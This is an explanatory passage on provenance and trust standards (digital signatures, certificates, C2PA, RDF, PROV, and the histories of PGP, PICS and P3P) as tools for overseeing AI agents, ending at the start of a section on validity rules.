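# Machine-readable provenance and trust standards for overseeing AI systems

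## What provenance records and signatures can establish

Provenance is the record of where a thing came from, what was done to it and who was responsible. For digital files, standards bodies have spent about thirty years designing formats that let one program write this record and another check it. These formats include vocabularies for describing a dataset's history, signed labels inside photographs and, more recently, logs of what AI systems do. Most combine machine-readable statements with digital signatures, which show who made the statements and whether anyone has changed them since.

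People who oversee AI systems have three things to trace: whether an AI system produced a given text or image, and which system; which sources are behind a system's claim; and what an AI agent did, and on whose authority. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions such as searching, buying or publishing. Each problem needs its own evidence. An "AI-generated" label on an image does not identify any sources, for example, and nobody can tell from a full list of sources whether anyone allowed the agent to publish.

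### A running example

A small invented case contains all three problems. A user at a heating company asks an AI agent for a short market report on heat pumps in Europe. The agent reads two web pages, one from a trade association and one from a newspaper, and queries the company's sales database. It then calls a second AI agent, which another firm runs, to draw a chart, and it publishes the result on the company's website. The report contains the sentence "Sales rose 12% last year." Two months later a customer disputes the figure, and an overseer (a manager, an auditor or a regulator) has to work out what happened. She would ask:

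- Which model, in which version, wrote the text, and what did people change afterwards?
- Does the copy that the customer has match the one that the agent published?
- Which page does the 12% come from, and what text stood on that page when the agent read it?
- Which database query produced the company's own figures, and did the agent copy them correctly?
- Where did the chart agent get the numbers that it plotted?
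- What did each agent do, in what order, and has anyone removed steps from the record?
- Did the user authorise publication, or only a draft?
- Did the chart agent have access to the sales database, and if so, who granted it?

Most of the answers exist only if software recorded them at the time. The newspaper can edit its page an hour after the agent's visit. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so the overseer can't rely on running the request again.

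### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of almost any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, specifies functions that produce digests of 160 to 512 bits. One of them, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a digest that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the digest, and the functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest. A function can later stop meeting that aim, as SHA-1, the oldest in the standard, did in 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same digest.

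If the report agent stored a digest of the newspaper page when it read the page, the overseer can later test whether an archived copy holds the same text. She still needs the copy, because nobody can rebuild a page from its digest. A digest can also change when the visible content doesn't, as when someone saves a photograph again at lower quality. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), contrasts these "hard" hashes with "soft" ones, which stay the same through minor edits. Soft hashes sometimes match the wrong image, so the study recommends that a person review possible matches.

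A digest alone can't reveal tampering by someone who can replace both the file and the digest, but a digital signature can. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. The signer's software computes the file's digest and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The verifier receives the file and the signature, recomputes the digest, and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it.

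RSA, the oldest of the three methods that NIST approves, shows the principle. The public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key a pair (n, d), where n is the product of two secret primes. Leaving aside the padding that real systems add, the signature on a digest h is

s = h^d mod n,

the remainder when one divides h^d by n. The verifier computes s^e mod n and accepts the signature if the result is h. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and h = 4, the signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the verifier gets back 16^3 mod 33 = 4. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out d from there. Real keys use an n of at least 2,048 bits, and their security depends on how hard it is to find the two primes.

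NIST does not expect any of the three methods to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for records that someone may need to check decades from now. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two further standards, approved in August 2024, that are meant to resist attacks by such computers.

### Certificates, revocation and trust lists

A signature is mathematically tied to a key, but the key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate links the key to a named owner. It is a small file containing a public key and the owner's name, signed by a certificate authority that first checks the applicant's identity. The authority should also check that the applicant holds the matching private key. Otherwise an impostor could obtain a certificate for someone else's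 public key and pose as the source of everything that person had signed.

The checking program must then verify the authority's own signature with a key from another certificate, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at an authority whose key the program accepts in advance because it is on a trust list. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies the form that certificates take on the internet. Browsers rely on this format, X.509, for secure connections.

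People decide who goes on a trust list, and different programs use different lists, so the same file can pass in one program and fail in another. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the body behind Content Credentials, a scheme of signed provenance for media files. In 2024 it set up its own list instead of adopting those that browsers or Adobe already had, and it admits authorities that meet its certificate policy (C2PA, 2025). A software library for checking C2PA files, documented on docs.rs, reports validity and trust separately. It returns "valid" if the file has the right structure and the cryptographic checks succeed, and "trusted" only if the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on the list.

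Keys leak and companies close, so an authority must be able to revoke a certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. The authority either publishes a signed list of revoked certificates or answers online queries about individual ones. Both methods work only if whoever relies on a certificate checks its status. A short lifetime limits the damage when nobody checks. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum life of web certificates from 398 days to 47. The cap fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will reach 47 in March 2029, according to UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025), a guide for the university's site administrators.

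Unlike a browser, which checks a certificate when it connects, an overseer may check a provenance record years after it was signed, when the signer's certificate has expired. A trusted timestamp solves this problem. An independent service signs the digest together with the time, which shows that the signature existed by then. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, relies on these timestamps so that a checker can establish indefinitely whether a certificate was valid at signing. An offline camera can add its timestamp later, but only while the certificate is still valid.

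### RDF and JSON-LD

Signatures work on any data, including data that no program can interpret. An overseer with thousands of reports to examine needs records that software can search and combine, and for this the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the Resource Description Framework, RDF. It reduces information to statements of three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. Three statements about the market report might read:

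```
report-17   source      page-1
report-17   creator     report-agent
page-1      publisher   trade-association
```

In real RDF, each of these names is a full web address, or shorthand for one, so that organisations don't accidentally use the same name for different things. Objects can also be plain values such as numbers and dates. Because page-1 is the object of one statement and the subject of another, a program can follow the links from the report to the trade association, even if the company wrote the first line and the association wrote the last. A set of statements forms an RDF graph, and a program can merge two graphs simply by pooling their statements.

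Most web services exchange data as JSON, a plain-text format of keys and values in braces. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2020), in *JSON-LD 1.1*, defined a way to write RDF in it. Here are the same three statements:

```
{ "@context": "report-context.jsonld", "@id": "report-17",
  "creator": "report-agent",
  "source": { "@id": "page-1", "publisher": "trade-association" } }
```

The context is a separate file that maps each short key, such as "source", to its full web address. A programmer who doesn't know RDF can ignore the entry that links to this file and read the rest as ordinary JSON.

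W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines asserting a statement as claiming that it is true, but RDF does not check the claim. Version 1.2, still a candidate standard in April 2026, adds a way to record a claim without asserting it, such as Bob's claim that Alice's surname is Liddell. The report agent could use this to record that the trade association claims 12% growth, which is safer than asserting that growth was 12%.

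RDF graphs also have no built-in notion of time. "Report-17 source page-1" identifies a web page, but not the version the agent read unless the record adds a date and a digest. The same graph can also be written in many ways, with the lines in a different order or the names shortened differently. Each changes the digest without changing the meaning, so a signature over the original text would no longer verify. Systems that sign RDF therefore canonicalize it first, which means rewriting it into one fixed form.

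### Five properties of a record

People often call a record "verified" without saying which of five separate properties they checked: whether it is well formed, unaltered, from the stated signer, complete, or true. A signature, together with a certificate that the checker accepts, establishes only that the record is unaltered and comes from the stated signer. The market report provides an example of each property.

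A record is well formed if it follows the rules of its format. Suppose the company's software writes the key "sources" where the context defines only "source". Sporny and colleagues specify that JSON-LD programs ignore keys the context does not define, so the overseer's program drops the report's source without an error message. The signature check on the file still passes because the faulty text has not changed since the company signed it.

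If someone changes 12% to 21% in the stored record, the digest no longer matches the signature and the check fails, as intended. The failed check does not show who made the change or what the original figure was. Someone could also avoid a failed check by deleting the signed record, leaving a report that looks the same as one that never had a record. Young and colleagues count removal among the main attacks on media provenance.

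A rival might publish a fake report under the company's name and sign it with its own key. The signature would be mathematically valid, but the report would fail verification because the rival has no certificate from an accepted authority tying its key to the company's name. However, a signature identifies only the key that was used. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run AI agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. If a company shared its signing keys in the same way, the overseer would learn that one of the company's agents had signed the report, but not which one.

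It is harder to establish that a record is complete. Suppose the agent also read a blog post, took the 12% from there, and logged only the other two pages. Every entry in the record would be genuine, and no calculation on the record could reveal the missing one. C2PA acknowledges that provenance is not always complete, since someone may edit a file with software that does not update its history. A transparency log, a shared record to which entries can only be added, can expose the later removal of an entry but cannot supply one that was never logged.

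Valid records and signatures do not show that a claim is true. Suppose the trade association made a mistake and sales actually rose 4%. The agent copies the wrong figure faithfully, logs the page and signs. All the checks succeed, but the report is still wrong. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2025), the W3C standard for signed claims, states that verifying a credential does not involve judging whether its claims are true, and leaves that judgement to whoever relies on them. A signature on a false statement is still useful because the signer cannot easily deny having made the statement, and the overseer knows whom to ask about it.

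### Four tests for a standard

A standard that produces sound records can still be of little use to an overseer, because its value also depends on what other people and software do. Four tests apply to every AI provenance standard.

1. Can it express the needed fact? A vocabulary with a term for "source" and none for "authorised by" can help with the disputed 12% but not with the question of who approved publication. PROV, the W3C's vocabulary for provenance, exists because RDF supplies only the grammar for such statements.

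2. Can a checker detect tampering? Photographs have long had fields for the date, place and camera, in formats such as Exif. Nobody signs these fields, and anyone with a free editing program can rewrite them.

3. Does anyone have a reason to produce the record, and anyone a reason to check it? The company that runs the report agent is best placed to keep a full log, and it may also be the party that the log would embarrass. Law can supply a motive. California's AI Transparency Act will require large online platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data in a widely adopted format and let users inspect it. Young and colleagues warn that the wording may also cover unsigned formats, in which case platforms would be showing the public information that anyone could have forged.

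4. Does the record survive copying between systems? For text it often does not. C2PA's signed metadata can travel inside a PDF or an Office document, but when a reader pastes a paragraph of the market report into an email, the record stays behind. Logs have a similar problem. The company holds the report agent's log and the other firm holds the chart agent's, and the overseer can join them only if both use the same name for the same request.

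## Early attempts at machine-readable trust on the web, 1991 to 2010

Between 1991 and 2005, programmers and standards bodies proposed several ways for software to work out whom and what to trust online. Users of the encryption program PGP vouched for each other's keys. Websites used PICS labels to describe their own content and P3P codes to describe their privacy practices. The planners of the Semantic Web wanted programs to exchange signed statements and check the reasoning that connected them. The cryptography mostly worked, but the schemes depended on people doing work that they found difficult or had no reason to do honestly.

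### PGP's web of trust

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting and signing email and files. *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (Zimmermann, 1994) promised secure communication with people the user had never met. This requires knowing that a stranger's public key really belongs to that stranger. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to verify this, but PGP relied on its users, who could check a friend's key in person and then sign it.

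Hansen (2019), who works on GnuPG, a free alternative to PGP, gives an example in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*. He and his friend John Hawley have met and confirmed each other's keys, and Hawley has done the same with H. Peter Anvin. To write to Anvin, Hansen searches a key server, a public directory where anyone can upload a key under any name. If it lists several keys for Anvin, Hansen picks the one that Hawley signed.

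GnuPG can follow such chains automatically once the user has rated how much she trusts each signer to check keys carefully. Under the rule in GnuPG's handbook, a key counts as valid if the user signed it personally, or if one fully trusted key or three marginally trusted keys signed it. Those signing keys must also be valid, and the path back to the user's own key can have at most five steps. GnuPG ignores signatures from people she has not rated, so the chains reach only one step beyond those whose carefulness she feels able to judge.

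Most people who tried PGP never reached the step of rating anyone. In the first laboratory test of the software, published in 1999, twelve experienced email users had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message to colleagues on a fictional election campaign. Only four succeeded, according to Sheng, Hyland and colleagues (2006), who ran a follow-up study on a later version. Eight of the twelve fetched their colleagues' keys from a key server. Three of them worried about whether the keys were genuine, but none of the three used the trust ratings PGP displayed.

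The software had improved little by 2015. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) asked ten pairs of students to exchange tax details using Mailvelope, a PGP extension for webmail. Only one pair succeeded. It took them 45 minutes, and one of the two already knew how public keys work. In seven pairs, someone encrypted a message with their own public key, so the recipient could not open it. Another participant emailed his friend his private key and its password, which would have let the friend sign messages in his name. The sample was small, and the study tested encryption rather than signature checking. But checking a signature also requires the right public key and some reason to trust it, and most of these students did not understand what the keys were for.

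The key servers had a separate weakness, in that they could not remove unwanted signatures. Hansen recalls that their designers, in the early 1990s, feared that governments would force operators to replace people's keys with false ones. They therefore designed the servers never to delete anything, and to compare directories regularly so that each could restore lost data from the others. But anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key, and the PGP format set no limit on the number. In June 2019 unknown attackers attached almost 150,000 signatures to Hansen's key and also flooded the key of another developer, Daniel Kahn Gillmor.

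The signatures were worthless as endorsements, but GnuPG still tried to process them. Importing Gillmor's key took Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, more than ten minutes of processor time. The damage also affected anyone who needed the keys to check a signature. Hansen recounts in *SKS Keyserver Network Attack* that he had signed a guide that helped dissidents in Venezuela get around internet interference. A reader who fetched his key from the servers to check the signature could have frozen her software. Slow code was partly to blame, since Neal (2019), a developer of the rival program Sequoia, imported Hansen's flooded key in 5.1 seconds. But no program could remove the false signatures from the servers.

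GnuPG's developers responded by making the program ignore, by default, other people's signatures on keys from key servers, which the attackers had exploited. The change came in GnuPG 2.2.17, released in July 2019. It protected users but cut the web of trust off from its main source of signatures. Some software still needed those signatures. Arch Linux's package manager, for example, uses the web of trust to verify keys that it does not already have, so Schwartz (2019), in *pacman-key*, proposed a patch to make it accept them again. The attacks continued, and Gallagher (2023), in *Flooding attack against synchronising keyservers*, reported about 3 million fake keys added in five days. Operators could not remove what the attackers added because the servers did not allow deletion, a rule that had protected the servers from censorship.

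### PICS content labels

PGP's signatures concerned only who owned a key, whereas the W3C's Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) was meant to describe what was on a page. W3C developed PICS in 1995 and 1996, while the US Congress was preparing a law against indecent material online. W3C wanted parents to be able to filter the web for their own children, so that governments would not have to filter it for everyone.

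PICS specified the format of a label and let any organisation define the scales. The best-known scales, RSACi, ran from 0 to 4 for nudity, sex, violence and language. A site owner filled in a questionnaire and pasted the resulting label into the page's code. The ratings in a label might be `n 0 s 0 v 2 l 1`, for no nudity or sex, some violence and mild bad language. In Internet Explorer, a parent could set a maximum for each scale and lock the settings with a password. The browser then blocked any page whose label exceeded one of these limits.

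Other organisations could also publish labels for pages they didn't own, through servers called label bureaus, and in 1998 W3C added a way to sign labels. In principle, a parent could then rely on labels from a church or a teachers' union instead of the site's own. In practice, most sites had no labels, and site owners wrote most of the labels that existed. The owner of a harmless site gained little from filling in the questionnaire, and some publishers objected to it. Large American news organisations decided in 1997 not to rate their reporting, because filters would have blocked war reports that were labelled honestly. Parents had to choose between blocking all unlabelled pages, which removed most of the web, and allowing them, which defeated the filter's purpose. In 2009 W3C replaced PICS with another labelling standard, POWDER, which also found few users.

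### P3P privacy policies

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002, let websites state their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. A site was supposed to publish a full policy in XML, a structured text format, listing what data it collected, why, who received them and how long it kept them. It could also send a short version, the compact policy, with each cookie (a small file that the site stores in the visitor's browser to recognise her later). Compact policies consist of three- or four-character codes. For example, `TEL` means that the site uses the data for telephone marketing, and `IND` means that it may keep them indefinitely.

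Internet Explorer acted on these codes, unlike most software that read machine-readable statements at the time. Its default setting focused on third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one the visitor is viewing, such as an advertising network. It rejected such a cookie if the policy stated that identifying data was collected without offering a choice, or if there was no policy. This gave sites a strong reason to send one. However, the browser checked only for particular combinations of codes that it classed as unacceptable. It ignored undefined codes and did not detect when required ones were missing.

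| Policy sent with a third-party cookie | Internet Explorer's default response |
|---|---|
| None | Reject |
| Truthful, admits using identifying data without a choice | Reject |
| False, claims acceptable practices | Accept |
| Meaningless, such as one invented code | Accept |

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured how sites responded. Cranor had served on the group that decided the standard's specifications, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010). The researchers collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used scripts to check for nonexistent codes, missing codes and codes that contradicted each other. They found errors in 11,176 policies, or 33.7%. Internet Explorer's default settings would have allowed cookies from about 98% of these sites.

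Some of the errors were typing mistakes, such as `TIA` for `TAI`. Others were harder to explain as accidents. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code `AMZN`. Facebook's was `HONK` in 2009. A year later it was `DSP LAW`, which mentions ways of settling disputes but gives no information about data. Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 had compact policies, 21 of which contained errors. TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 134 sites with faulty policies.

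Many administrators had copied a policy that made the browser accept their cookies. Microsoft's support pages recommended `CAO PSA OUR`, which lacks required codes, to fix a technical problem with frames. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times. They found a longer string, from a blog post at the publisher O'Reilly, 4,360 times, and it passed every automated test. The researchers then looked for the ordinary privacy policies of 30 sites that used the longer string. They could not find one for half of the sites, and none of the other 15 policies matched the codes.

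Most of the sites came from the cache of a privacy search engine, so the error rate may not hold for the whole web. A few hosting companies also supplied many of the faulty policies, with tripod.com alone accounting for 23%. Counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 23.7%. On the other hand, the scripts could not detect false statements in well-formed policies, and the 30 sites suggest that there were many.

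Sites that published false policies faced almost no consequences. Visitors never saw the codes, and the browser did not check them. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. Leon and colleagues thought that the US Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive policies, but by 2010 it had not done so. An advertising network that published an honest policy also risked having its cookies blocked. The researchers expected fewer errors if Internet Explorer rejected faulty policies, but warned that sites might switch to errors that are harder to detect. Requiring signatures would not have prevented faulty policies, since Amazon could have signed `AMZN`.

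### The Semantic Web's proof and trust layers

PICS and P3P each had a small vocabulary for one purpose. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had a more general plan. In 1997 he imagined an "Oh, yeah?" button that readers could press when they doubted a page, to make the browser look for reasons to trust it. From 1998 he described a Semantic Web on which programs could combine statements from any site and draw conclusions from them.

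A diagram he presented in 2000 shows the plan as a stack of layers. Web addresses and common text formats are at the bottom. The next layers are RDF, for statements, and ontologies, which define terms and how they relate (for instance, every heat pump is a heating appliance). Rules of logic are above those, then proof, and trust is at the top. Digital signatures run up the side.

Suppose that a wholesaler sells refrigerant only to certified installers, and an installer named Anna places an order. Her program would send the wholesaler a proof with three parts: a signed statement from a college that Anna passed its exam, a signed statement from a regulator that anyone who passes this exam is certified, and the conclusion that Anna is certified. The wholesaler's program checks that the signatures are valid and that the conclusion follows, so it doesn't have to search for evidence or construct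 the argument itself, which can be slow. The trust layer determines whether to accept the college's statements about exams and the regulator's statements about certification.

W3C later published standards for RDF and ontologies, but none for proof or trust. One obstacle was that RDF had no good way to refer to a set of statements. The regulator could publish ten statements, but another program had no standard way to record that the regulator had asserted those ten and not an eleventh that someone had added. Verifiable credentials, which came much later, cover the college's signed statement about Anna but not the chain of reasoning.

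### Named graphs

In *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust*, Carroll, Bizer and colleagues (2005) proposed a small addition to RDF called the named graph. A named graph is a set of RDF statements with a web address as its name. Other statements can use the name to describe the whole set, for example by giving its author or date. A name permanently belongs to one set, so two documents that give different sets under the same name contradict each other.

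The proposal also included terms for stating whether a publisher asserts a graph or quotes it. Asserting a graph means endorsing it as true, and quoting it means passing it on without comment, as a news service does when it republishes someone else's article. An authority, meaning a person, a company or a software agent acting for either, takes responsibility for the assertion or quotation.

The 12% claim from the heat-pump report shows how this works. In the following simplified code, the trade association publishes the claim as graph G1, and the heating company quotes it in G2:

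```
G1 { heat-pump-sales  growth  "12%" .
     G1  assertedBy  G1 .
     G1  authority   trade-association }

G2 { G1  quotedBy    G2 .
     G1  digest      "9f3c..." .
     G2  assertedBy  G2 .
     G2  authority   heating-company .
     heating-company  certificate  "30a1..." .
     G2  signature   "b71e..." }
```

The line "G1 assertedBy G1" has the force of "I hereby assert this", although it looks circular. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the promise to pay printed on Bank of England notes. The assertion counts only if the named authority authorised the graph, since anyone could have written G1 and put the association's name in it.

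G2 is harder to fake. The company canonicalizes G1, computes its digest and includes the digest in G2. It then signs all of G2 except the line that holds the signature. This one signature protects both graphs, because if someone changed the 12% in G1, the graph would no longer match the digest in G2.

Each reader decides which graphs to accept. The simplest policy that Carroll and colleagues describe is to accept any graph that someone explicitly asserts. A program with this policy accepts both G1 and G2, so it accepts as fact that sales grew by 12%. The researchers point out that it would accept fraudulent assertions just as readily. A stricter program accepts only graphs with a valid signature and a certificate that it trusts, so it accepts G2 and rejects G1. It then accepts as fact that the heating company quoted a claim of 12% growth attributed to the association, but not that the association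 made the claim or that sales grew by 12%.

An overseer needs this distinction to tell whether a company vouches for a figure or only repeats it. W3C standardized the proposal's named graphs but not its terms for asserting and quoting. A W3C (2004) interest-group page announced the aim of bringing named graphs into the standards process, and W3C's query language SPARQL included them in 2008. In 2014 W3C added them to RDF but did not define what a graph's name means, so a database can store where each set of statements came from without recording whether anyone endorsed it.

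### Doctorow's objection and schema.org

A better vocabulary would not have helped if people entered bad data, and the writer Cory Doctorow argued in *Metacrap* (2001) that they would. He lists seven obstacles to reliable metadata, meaning data that describe other data, such as titles, keywords and prices. People lie for attention or money. They are lazy, and leave files named "UNTITLED.DOC". They are careless even when it could lose them money. A search on eBay for "plam" found nine "Plam Pilots", which buyers searching for "Palm" would miss, so the sellers could expect lower bids. People also judge themselves poorly. The remaining obstacles concern the vocabularies themselves, because competing firms want categories and measures that favour their own products, and reasonable people describe the same thing differently.

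Doctorow prefers metadata that comes from observing what people do. His main example is Google's use of links between pages to estimate which ones people value. He also cites the television-ratings company Nielsen. Families who kept written logs reported watching a lot of educational and prestige television. When Nielsen replaced the logs with boxes that recorded the channel, it found much more wrestling and Jerry Springer. The same difference exists between a log that separate software records while an AI agent works and an account that the model writes afterwards.

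P3P and the keywords tag, a hidden list of search terms in early web pages, both support much of Doctorow's argument. Google confirmed in 2009 that it ignored the tag in ranking because so many site owners had filled it with popular but irrelevant words. But people also manipulate observed data once it is worth money. When links began to raise a page's rank, people started to sell them and to build networks of sites to supply them.

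Schema.org fits less well with Doctorow's view that no amount of convenience would overcome people's laziness. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011 as a shared vocabulary for marking up web content such as recipes, products and events, and it later added ClaimReview, for fact-checkers' verdicts. If a recipe page's code gives the cooking time and average rating, a search engine can show both beneath the link, which makes the listing more noticeable. In 2016 Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, who helped to develop the vocabulary at Google and Microsoft, reported that 31.3% of pages in a sample of 10 billion used it. The prospect of a more noticeable listing persuaded many sites to add the markup, and publishing software helped by writing much of it automatically.

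He was more accurate about lying. Businesses marked up flattering reviews of themselves to get gold stars in search results, and in September 2019 Google stopped showing stars for reviews of a business that appear on its own website. Google also requires that markup match what visitors see on the page, and sites that break this rule can lose their enhanced listings. Internet Explorer, by contrast, accepted cookies from any site whose codes avoided a few combinations. Search engines' software can confirm that a recipe's markup and text both give a cooking time of 30 minutes, but not that the dish takes that long to cook.

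## The W3C provenance vocabulary and its use in science, 2006 to 2026

Websites add schema.org markup because it improves their search listings, while scientists wanted machine-readable records so that they could repeat computations. To do that, they need to know which data, programs and settings produced a result, and much of their software could record these details automatically. PROV, the W3C's provenance vocabulary, grew out of this work. W3C published it in 2013 for the whole web, but it has spread mainly among research groups whose software writes the records for them.

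### From the Provenance Challenges to PROV

Database researchers began to study provenance around 1990. They labeled records and carried the labels through each query, so that every result showed which records it came from. In the 2000s the developers of workflow engines took up the subject. A scientific workflow is a series of programs that pass data to one another, and a workflow engine runs them in the right order. Several engines already kept a history of each run, but in different formats.

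*The First Provenance Challenge*, by Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues, describes how about 50 researchers met in Chicago in May 2006 and agreed to compare their systems by giving them all the same task. The task was a 15-step workflow that combined brain scans into an average brain. Four steps compared new scans with a reference brain and calculated how to adjust their shape, and four more made the adjustments. One step averaged the results, three cut slices through the average, and three turned the slices into pictures. Teams could replace the programs with dummies that returned prepared outputs, because the challenge was about the provenance records rather than the image processing.

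Each system then had to answer nine queries. One was to find everything that led to a particular picture, and another was to find every comparison step that used a certain mathematical model and ran on a Monday. Seventeen teams responded, and most could answer all nine. But the teams used different terms and some queries were ambiguous, so the organisers could not tell whether everyone had reached the same answers.

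In a second challenge, which began that December, 14 teams exchanged records. Different systems ran different steps of one workflow, and each team had to query the combined history as if its own system had run every step. The discussions afterwards led to the Open Provenance Model (OPM), which *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) calls the first community-driven model for provenance. OPM described a run as artifacts such as files, the processes that used and made them, and the agents that controlled the processes. In a third challenge in 2009, teams exported their systems' records in OPM and imported other teams' records.

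Later that year W3C set up a group to study whether the web needed a standard. It collected more than 30 use cases and condensed them into three scenarios: a news site that gathers material from elsewhere, a disease outbreak in which scientific analysis shapes public policy, and a business contract. The group also compared existing vocabularies with OPM and found that many shared its core concepts. A successor group wrote the standard between 2011 and 2013, over 152 teleconferences and 8,820 public emails. It renamed OPM's artifacts "entities" and its processes "activities". In May 2012, after feedback on the drafts, W3C (2012) moved the rules for checking records into a separate document, so that people could write simple records without first studying the rules.

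W3C published twelve PROV documents on 30 April 2013. Dublin Core's *PROV* lists them by audience. Four are Recommendations, W3C's name for finished standards. PROV-DM defines the concepts, PROV-O expresses them in RDF, PROV-N is a notation for human readers, and PROV-CONSTRAINTS gives the rules for checking provenance records.

### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines an entity as a "physical, digital, conceptual, or other kind of thing with some fixed aspects", such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does. PROV's agents include people, organisations and any running software, so both a grammar checker and an AI agent can be agents.

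The phrase "fixed aspects" is there because things change. The BBC's home pages on 3 and 4 April 2012 share a web address but are separate entities in PROV. The specializationOf relation connects each of them to the BBC home page in general. Likewise, the newspaper page that the report agent read and the same page after an edit are separate entities.

Seven relations make up the rest of PROV's core.

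| Relation | Meaning | Example from the heat-pump report |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | Writing the report used the newspaper page |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | Writing produced the report |
| wasDerivedFrom | Someone made one entity by transforming, updating or building on another | The chart derives from a table of sales |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used some unnamed entity that another produced | Writing depended on something that the drawing activity produced |
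| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The chart agent took part in drawing |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity's existence | The newspaper is responsible for its page |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The report agent acted for the user |

PROV's relations point back in time, from a result to what came before it. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2013) defines them as RDF terms, so a program can merge PROV statements from different sources as it can any other RDF graphs. Writers can add details such as the time of an event, an entity's role in an activity, or the plan, a set of steps that an agent intended to follow.

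In PROV, an activity can use one entity and produce another without the second deriving from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV has no test for derivation, so whoever writes the record decides whether one entity derives from another.

PROV defines responsibility just as loosely. W3C's study group had asked for a relation in which an agent controls an activity. The group that wrote PROV chose association instead, which covers the director of a play, an actor in it, its funder and a spectator. Delegation can form chains, as when a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for the head of department, who acts for the university. All of them bear some responsibility for what the student does, but PROV does not specify how much. An overseer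 can therefore use a PROV record to find out whom to question, but not to determine how much responsibility each party bears.

### The market report as a PROV record

Here is part of the heat-pump case in PROV-N, with line numbers added:

```
 1  used(query, sales-database)
 2  wasGeneratedBy(sales-table, query)
 3  used(draw, sales-table)
 4  wasGeneratedBy(chart, draw)
 5  used(write, page-1)
 6  used(write, page-2)
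 7  used(write, chart)
 8  wasGeneratedBy(report-17, write)
 9  wasAssociatedWith(draw, chart-agent)
10  actedOnBehalfOf(chart-agent, report-agent, draw)
11  actedOnBehalfOf(report-agent, user, write)
```

The activities are `query`, `draw` and `write`. The entities `page-1` and `page-2` are the trade association's page and the newspaper's page as they stood when the agent read them. A full record would also declare each entity, activity and agent, give the times, and use web addresses as names.

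To find out where the chart agent got the numbers it plotted, the overseer starts at the chart and works backward. Line 4 leads to the activity `draw`, line 3 to the sales table, line 2 to the query and line 1 to the company's sales database. Neither web page is on this path, so according to the record the chart shows the company's own figures. However, the record does not state that the chart derives from the table, and a program cannot infer it, because the agent could have received the table and plotted something else. The company would have to add `wasDerivedFrom(chart, sales-table)` to state the derivation.

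She also wants to know on whose authority the chart agent worked. Line 9 connects `draw` to the chart agent, which acted for the report agent (line 10). The report agent acted for the user, but only while writing (line 11), and PROV has no rule that extends this delegation to the drawing. The overseer will have to ask whether the user knew about the other firm's software and agreed to let it see the sales figures.

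### Bundles

The other firm has its own log of the drawing, and the overseer needs to keep its statements apart from the heating company's. PROV provides bundles for this purpose. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity, so other statements can describe who produced it and when. PROV's designers call this the provenance of provenance. The chart firm's log could look like this:

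```
bundle chart-firm-log
  used(draw, sales-table)
  wasGeneratedBy(chart, draw)
endBundle

entity(chart-firm-log, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(chart-firm-log, chart-firm)
```

Bundles are closely related to the named graphs that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2005, partly to record provenance. But PROV has no equivalent of their terms for asserting and quoting, so the last line above shows that the chart firm is responsible for the log's existence, but not whether the firm vouches for its contents.

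An overseer can merge two bundles into a third and record that it derives from both. She should keep the originals, because the merged bundle does not show which log each statement came from. The originals may also disagree. PROV's designers wanted different and even contradictory accounts of the same thing to coexist, since the web has no single authority on where things come from. If the company's log shows that the chart agent used this year's sales table and the firm's log shows that it used last year's, PROV can hold both accounts, but the overseer needs other evidence to decide between them.

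### Validity rules

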